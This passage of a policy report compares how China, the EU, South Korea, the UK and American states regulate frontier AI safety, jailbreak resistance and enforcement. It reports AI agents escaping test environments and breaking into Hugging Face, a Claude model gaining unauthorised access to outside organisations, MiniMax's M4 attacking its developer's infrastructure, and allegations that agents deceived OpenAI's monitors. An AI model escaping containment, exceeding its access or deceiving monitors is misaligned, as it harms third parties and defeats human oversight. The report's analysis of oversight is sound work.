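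Some Chinese developers have adopted their own measures against more dangerous capabilities, which the national tests do not measure. According to Ma's *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026), MiniMax held back some capabilities of its M4 model from the general release and planned to offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. In the company's own tests, M4 had broken modern encryption schemes and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure. Around the start of December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

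### Which services have to comply

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a bank that runs a model solely for its own staff, or a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public. A Chinese company that sells access only to customers abroad also seems to need no filing. A company's most capable model can therefore remain outside the system until the company offers it to the Chinese public.

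The Measures regulate services rather than the publication of model weights. Moonshot must follow them when it offers Kimi K3 to the Chinese public, and so must any other company that builds a public Chinese service on the downloaded weights. They do not apply to someone who runs a copy in Brazil for Brazilian users.

Companies that build apps on another company's model follow a lighter procedure. If the model's provider has already filed it, they register the app with the local internet regulator. The 2024 document required these services to use a filed model, which ruled out unfiled foreign models. Owners of live apps also have to display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

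The standard also covers models that run on a user's own device. The user must activate the service through an official channel. The device must screen answers with a keyword list, keep safety logs, and be able to receive security updates when it is online. These conditions give the provider some of the control it would have over a hosted model, but only while the user keeps the official software.

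By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). This was up from 988 services and 598 apps on 30 June, according to Yicai's report on filings to that date (2026). These figures do not include refusals or test results, so they do not show how often services have been kept from the public for missing a pass mark.

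A provider that breaks the Measures faces penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism, or order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they must order it to suspend the service. Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration ask other authorities to take "technical measures" against a service from abroad, which presumably means blocking it.

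Chinese regulators can therefore suspend a service, and they have published a numerical standard for it to meet. The American debate tries to separate these two powers. It is less clear how consistently Chinese regulators use them. In a note on its translation of the 2025 standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that the stricter provisions were enforceable, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China.

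### A new benchmark and a promised law

In July 2026, a research centre under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark. The centre had also helped to draft the 2025 standard. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the project responds to concerns such as data leaks and false answers. The centre considered existing frameworks inadequate for complex safety problems and wanted a standard testing platform that companies could use to show compliance.

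The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The South China Morning Post reported that it will include 31 risks in five categories. The national standard has the same numbers, so the lists may well be the same. The main addition is testing by deliberate attack, in which automated tools will feed models many unusual or altered inputs under human oversight. One aim is to curb jailbreaks.

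Each company now writes its own test questions, a weakness that a common platform could remove. But the announcement included no pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks, and the industry ministry does not run the filing system. The benchmark would become a condition of offering a model only if the Cyberspace Administration adopted it or a new rule required it.

A new law might eventually do so. China still has no national statute devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). On 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that the government would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle. In July, it had already promised to speed up the law, according to IT Home's report on the planned AI Law (2026).

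*China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, 2026) reported that commission official Wang Ruomeng also called on developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and guidance to ease the cost of compliance, and regulatory sandboxes would let them try out new products under supervision. It is unclear from the announcement whether the law would keep the present pass marks, add one for jailbreaks or extend testing to models not yet offered to the public.

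## 2024 to 2026: European Union duties for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but it doesn't set pass marks as China does. Each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify the decision to the European Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, which is the EU's executive, has been able to fine developers that don't comply and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. By early December, its only known formal steps were requests for information.

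### How the Act covers a hosted model

The Act became law in 2024. Like EU rules for toys or machinery, it attaches duties to placing a product on the market. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. The user does not have to receive a copy. The Act's preamble lists programming interfaces among the ways to place a model on the market, alongside downloads and physical copies, and Commission guidelines of July 2025 add cloud services and chatbots. An American developer that sells a customer in Lyon access to a model in Virginia is therefore covered. The Commission does not need to establish whether any software or technology crossed a border, a requirement that made cloud services hard to regulate under American export law.

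Every developer of a general-purpose model has basic duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting it.

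The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. It can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four duties:

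- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks on it;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from intruders.

The risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Jailbreaks are relevant to several of these risks, but Article 55 does not specify how many attacks a model must withstand.

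### What developers promise under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not follow the Code must show compliance another way. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

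That chapter requires a developer to write a risk framework and apply it before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the developer identifies possible disasters, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. The developer also defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and explains what would make the risk in each tier acceptable.

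A developer might, for example, define a tier for models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and decide to release such models only with classifiers of a certain strength. It would have to leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may find ways around the classifiers. If the risk were still unacceptable, the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It must explain all this in a report to the AI Office before release.

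The Code calls for safeguards that are sufficiently robust against deliberate attacks such as jailbreaking, but it doesn't define "sufficiently" with a number. Two developers could therefore choose different limits and both comply, if each had good reasons. A developer cannot satisfy the law merely by following its own framework, though, because the AI Office can find the framework inadequate.

Under the Code, developers must also let qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get enough time and computing power, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test prompts without permission.

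The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies' arrangements for outside testing of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI gave some testers a version without safety training or filters, but none had continuous access for more than three weeks before release. Google DeepMind did not name its testers but let them switch off the filters. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. A few weeks may be enough to find obvious weaknesses, but attackers can keep looking for as long as the model is on sale.

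### Whether Europe could add a pass mark

A harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could set a pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks. A developer that meets such a standard is legally presumed to have complied with the duties it covers. If the standards bodies refuse to write one or fail to deliver it, the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself. Either document could require, for instance, that no more than one attack in 1,000 extract instructions for a nerve agent.

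Neither would be strictly binding, because a developer could still show that a different approach was good enough. China's "recommended" standard is similar in this respect. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, but the threshold determines only which models the duties cover. Requiring every developer to reach a particular score, with no alternative, would probably require an amendment to the Act.

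The Commission might come closer to setting a minimum safety requirement in a single case. After evaluating a model, it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, and the request could presumably specify a test result. Other developers would learn what had satisfied the Commission only if it published the terms.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has increasingly severe enforcement powers, which it does not always have to use in order. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. A company that ignores a first request gets a second and then risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

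If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, and can ask for every kind of access the developer's own employees have. It may also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests and prepare for them.

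Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses a request.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

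In an emergency, when a model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can include keeping the model off the market, and they require only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

This is the nearest European equivalent of the June order to Anthropic, but it would be harder to use over a single jailbreak. The Act does not forbid models that can be jailbroken, so the Commission would have to find that the developer had probably assessed the risk badly or chosen inadequate safeguards. A developer might also dispute the power itself, because the regulation relies on two articles of the Act that let the Commission set procedures for evaluations and fines. A court might doubt that procedural rules can create a power to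 ban a product.

### The first months of enforcement

The powers took effect on schedule. A few weeks earlier, the EU had amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the powers to enforce them. Models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendment enlarged the AI Office's role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office now also enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices when one company supplies both the model and the application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

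The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the office had asked how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office did not send the safety questions to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

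Two incidents then became the main test of the Act. OpenAI had disclosed in July that AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

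Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these might begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised under the Code to assess risks throughout development, which helps the Commission's argument, but a voluntary code cannot bring excluded activities under the Act. If the lawyers are right, a company's most capable model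 may be largely outside the Act until the company starts to sell it. The exemption would not cover a hosted model that customers in the EU already use.

### Developers, hosts and customers in different countries

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", as quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Unless its model is open and without systemic risk, a foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents and answers the AI Office.

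A developer that wants to avoid the Act has to clearly exclude the EU market. Under the 2025 guidelines, another company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway takes on the developer's duties.

A cloud host does not take on those duties just by running a model. If Amazon serves Claude from a data centre in Frankfurt, Anthropic remains responsible because it developed the model and sells it under its own name. Under the guidelines, a developer also remains responsible for a model it uploads to another company's repository. A host would be responsible for a model that it developed, or had someone develop for it, and sold under its own name.

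Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission powers over Anthropic, as the developer, but not over Amazon, as the host. This leaves a gap on services such as Bedrock, where Amazon controls the machines and the logs.

Under the guidelines, a customer who modifies a model becomes responsible for the modified version only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the customer would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. This exempts businesses that adapt a model to their own documents, as well as anyone who trains an open model to stop refusing harmful requests, which takes far less computation than the threshold. The problem is smaller with a hosted model, because the developer or host can inspect the customer's training data and keep its classifiers running.

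The Act is weakest against a developer with no staff, bank accounts or property in Europe. The Commission could fine such a company but might never collect the money, because courts elsewhere do not usually enforce foreign governments' penalties. France's data protection authority had similar trouble with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. It fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, then added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had complied.

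The Commission's main leverage against a company like that is access to the European market. Large European customers would probably avoid a model that the Commission had told its developer to withdraw, and hosts with business in Europe might drop it. But Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission order a host to drop the model, or order internet providers to block a foreign service, as China's rules appear to allow. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's questions, which suggests that the Act reaches foreign companies that want European customers.

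### Vagueness, cost and speed

Critics object that words like "acceptable" and "adequate" give companies too little guidance and regulators too little to enforce. When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, it complained of legal uncertainty and said the Code went beyond the Act. By contrast, The Future Society and two other safety groups objected in a November 2026 open letter, which Uuk describes, that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those claims, including test results and the amount of computation used in training.

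Supporters of flexible duties usually argue that a fixed score would soon be out of date. Attackers invent new techniques, and a developer could train its model to pass a known test without making it much safer. An adequacy standard lets the AI Office demand more as methods improve. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the office having the expertise to recognise a weak assessment and being willing to reject it. Until the office publishes some decisions, developers will have to guess which assessments it will accept.

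Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. They have to write frameworks and reports, pay for evaluations and keep records for ten years, but this work probably costs little compared with training a model with more than 10^25 operations, which few companies can afford. Many of those companies already had safety policies before the Commission could enforce the Act. The burden could be heavier for a new company with a small staff that crosses the threshold, and falling computing prices will bring more companies over it.

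More evidence supports the complaint about slow enforcement. For a year, the duties applied to developers but the Commission could not fine them. Four months after that year ended, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any developer. Soares reported in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

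The European Commission replies that it gets results without formal cases. On its help page for the Act, it calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. This may well be quicker than litigation, but outsiders cannot see what developers changed as a result. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and urged the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. American pressure may also make the Commission cautious. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

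### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and resembles the European law on a smaller scale. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other conditions. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, prepare for safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry, but the law does not set a minimum level of safety that a system must reach. It covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The ministry can investigate and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, losing Korean customers would matter much more than the fine.

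The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models under agreements with developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the AI Security Institute examined an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions. It also tested GPT-5's cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and tried to get past OpenAI's safeguards. If the AI Security Institute finds a serious jailbreak, it can tell the developer and advise ministers, but it has no statutory power to delay a release or order a repair. Developers can decline to take part without penalty.

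## 2025 to 2026: American state laws and consumer-protection suits

Three American states have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. California's has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin in 2028. None of these laws sets a safety level that models must meet or clearly lets officials reject a safeguard for being too weak. State attorneys general can also use older and much broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, as California did when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026.

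### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. All three laws cover hosted models, because a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for others to use. Unlike American export law, their definitions make no exception for open models. A cloud host has no duties under these laws for a model another company trained.

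The laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition leaves out some of the harm that jailbreaks can cause. If a criminal gets a jailbroken model to write malware and then personally directs an attack on a hospital, the attack probably isn't covered, however much damage it does.

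Each large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The state laws therefore cover some models that are not yet on sale, while the EU's AI Act may not cover them.

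| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

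All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A jailbreak alone is rarely a "critical safety incident". An incident qualifies only if a theft of model weights or a loss of control kills or injures someone, a catastrophic risk causes harm, or the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a researcher found a prompt that unlocked instructions for a nerve agent, the developer would not have to report it unless a catastrophe followed.

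### Whether officials can reject a weak safeguard

California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, for making a misleading statement about its risks, or for breaking its own safety framework. If a company promises not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until its classifiers block 99% of test attacks, and then releases the model at 95%, it has broken the law. A competitor that promised only "appropriate" classifiers could probably release a model at 95% without breaking the law. The first company could also lower its promise to 95% before the release, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments, although the public can see which companies have made them.

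Legislators in California and New York had tried to go further. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky models in 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's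 *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which she signed in March 2026, replaced the ban with duties close to California's.

New York may still be the most likely of the three states to set a minimum standard. The final law creates an office in the state's financial regulator, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the office's power to make rules as broad. In May 2026, the RAISE Act's sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. The bill was still in committee in June. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to the New York State Senate (2026), and could presumably include test results. Gounardes may have doubted that the office already had this power, or that it would use it unless required to.

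Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors see unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the developer. They assess its internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. Auditors could therefore catch a developer that ignored its own limits, but not one that set weak limits and followed them.

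Illinois also forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, although the filing requirement resembles a licence. The engrossed text sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces a statute against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. A developer would be an obvious target for a deception claim if it advertised that its model could not help anyone build a weapon when its own tests showed that it could. A developer that said nothing about its safeguards would be harder to accuse of deception.

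A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. Under the federal test, it must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. New York adopted much the same test in March 2026, according to PRIA's *New York S 8811*. Under either test, officials can argue that a safeguard was too weak even if the developer kept every promise. They can in principle act before anyone is hurt, but likely injury is much easier to prove after an injury has happened.

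The FTC has used this power against companies with poor data security. In 2015, a federal appeals court let it pursue the hotel company Wyndham, whose systems hackers had breached three times. Wyndham settled and agreed to yearly security audits for 20 years. In 2018, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. An FTC order to make a model "reasonably resistant" to jailbreaks could fail for the same reason, so the agency would probably need an agreed test before it could require a level of resistance.

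States have begun to use their general laws against AI developers. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. The state is suing under its consumer-protection statute and for negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It seeks damages, a court order and up to $10,000 per violation.

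### California's case against OpenAI

Florida's case is about a hosted model that the public was already using, while California's is about the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it uses in its public models, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

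The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

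The complaint cites two general statutes in its heading. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. Nuisance law fits the case because any computer connected to the internet could be the next target, so the people at risk may never have used an OpenAI product.

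The heading does not mention SB 53, although the state can use the ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce other statutes. The attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, since it apparently killed or injured no one and did far less than $1 billion of damage. The state could perhaps argue that it was one because the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitors. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its requirement that developers follow their own frameworks look like better fits.

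California wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the practices, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The penalties would be $400,000 if it counted only the 80 losses of control, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians.

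If California wins, the judge could order OpenAI to test dangerous models only in isolated environments, monitor them continuously and let an outside expert check its compliance. The judge seems much less likely to require a jailbreak score for ChatGPT, because the case is mainly about how OpenAI handles unreleased models. OpenAI could agree to one in a settlement, as Wyndham agreed to audits. A judgment or settlement would bind only OpenAI, and a contested case could take years.

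### Federal pre-emption and the President's order

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Several bills would pre-empt state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a general statute doing so. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). SB 53 already allows for some federal control. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, and California may let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own.

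President Trump tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states that had such laws. The order binds federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

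The Justice Department has since intervened in a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, which covers discrimination in decisions such as hiring. In August 2026, it supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The department's support may influence a judge, but the department still has to show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Neither state's law addresses catastrophic risk, so a defeat for either state would not necessarily threaten SB 53.

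### One service for fifty states

Even when Congress has passed no relevant law, the Constitution limits how much a state may burden interstate trade. Courts usually strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state companies. They can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, though they rarely do.

A state minimum safety score for hosted models would test this rule. A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for Illinois, so a requirement there to refuse a larger share of harmful requests would probably change the model for everyone. The developer could more easily add a stricter classifier for users in Illinois, but it cannot always tell where a user is. A business customer may also serve people in many states through one account.

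Recent case law favours the states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs raised in very small enclosures. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, and producers had complained that they would have to change how they farmed across the country. A developer challenging a state AI law would now probably need to show more than a nationwide effect. Its case would be stronger if two states set incompatible standards, such as one requiring models to refuse certain cybersecurity questions and another requiring them to answer.

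The existing laws mostly avoid this problem because a developer can write one framework and publish it for all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard for that reason. New York also limits the RAISE Act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests this limit may help the law survive a legal challenge. The limit excludes few hosted models, however, because almost any widely sold service has users in New York.

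## Early 2026: supply-chain and procurement powers

The US government can restrict an AI product without a safety statute. The Commerce Department can ban information technology linked to foreign adversaries or attach conditions to its use. Federal agencies can exclude suppliers they consider security risks and, like any customer, refuse to buy products that do not meet their terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that, according to Quartz (2026), it had never used against an American company. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted the use of its models too much.

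### Technology from foreign adversaries

In Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, President Trump gave the Commerce Department power over transactions in information technology designed, made or supplied by companies tied to a "foreign adversary". The department's list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The order relies on the 1977 emergency statute at issue in the tariff case. The department can act if a transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

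Under the department's rules, a "transaction" includes using a product and providing software updates for it. The department sends the parties an initial finding, and they have 30 days to object or propose remedies. The department can then forbid the transaction, allow it, or allow it on conditions. Its first ban under the order, in June 2024, stopped the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. In January 2025 the department issued a rule for a whole class of products, banning certain Chinese and Russian software and hardware from internet-connected cars.

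A Chinese model on an American cloud would be a harder case. Amazon and Microsoft began hosting the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. They run their own copies, so customers' prompts do not have to go to China. But DeepSeek designed the model, which is probably enough to bring it under the rules. The department could order both hosts to drop R1, or let them offer it only with a classifier that blocks a given share of test attacks, which would amount to a minimum safety requirement for that one model.

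The hosts could challenge such an order on at least two grounds. The 1977 statute covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and they could argue that DeepSeek gave up its interest in R1's weights by releasing them under a licence that lets anyone use and change them, though it presumably still owns the copyright. The statute also exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights. Even if the department won, it could use this power only on technology with a link to a foreign adversary, so it could not set a standard for Claude or ChatGPT, even if they were easy to jailbreak.

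### The government as a customer

The government already uses its contracts to influence model outputs. In Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and to write those requirements into their contracts. An agency's contracts could also set a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

Cloud services for federal agencies generally also need authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that checks their security. FedRAMP's highest level has about 400 requirements on matters such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data and what happens after a break-in. Claude received authorisation at that level in June 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The requirements protect the government's data but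 do not include tests of how a model answers harmful requests.

If the government added a jailbreak test, developers might give the public the same safeguards to avoid maintaining two versions, but the government often wants a version with fewer safeguards. Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security customers, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

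The government would probably have trouble using its contracts to control what suppliers sell to other customers. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a statute meant to make procurement economical and efficient. Several appeals courts held that the statute probably did not allow this. A rule requiring every federal AI supplier's public products to meet a minimum safety standard would be open to the same challenge, though the government could defend it more easily if agencies used those products.

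### How the Pentagon came to exclude Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk.

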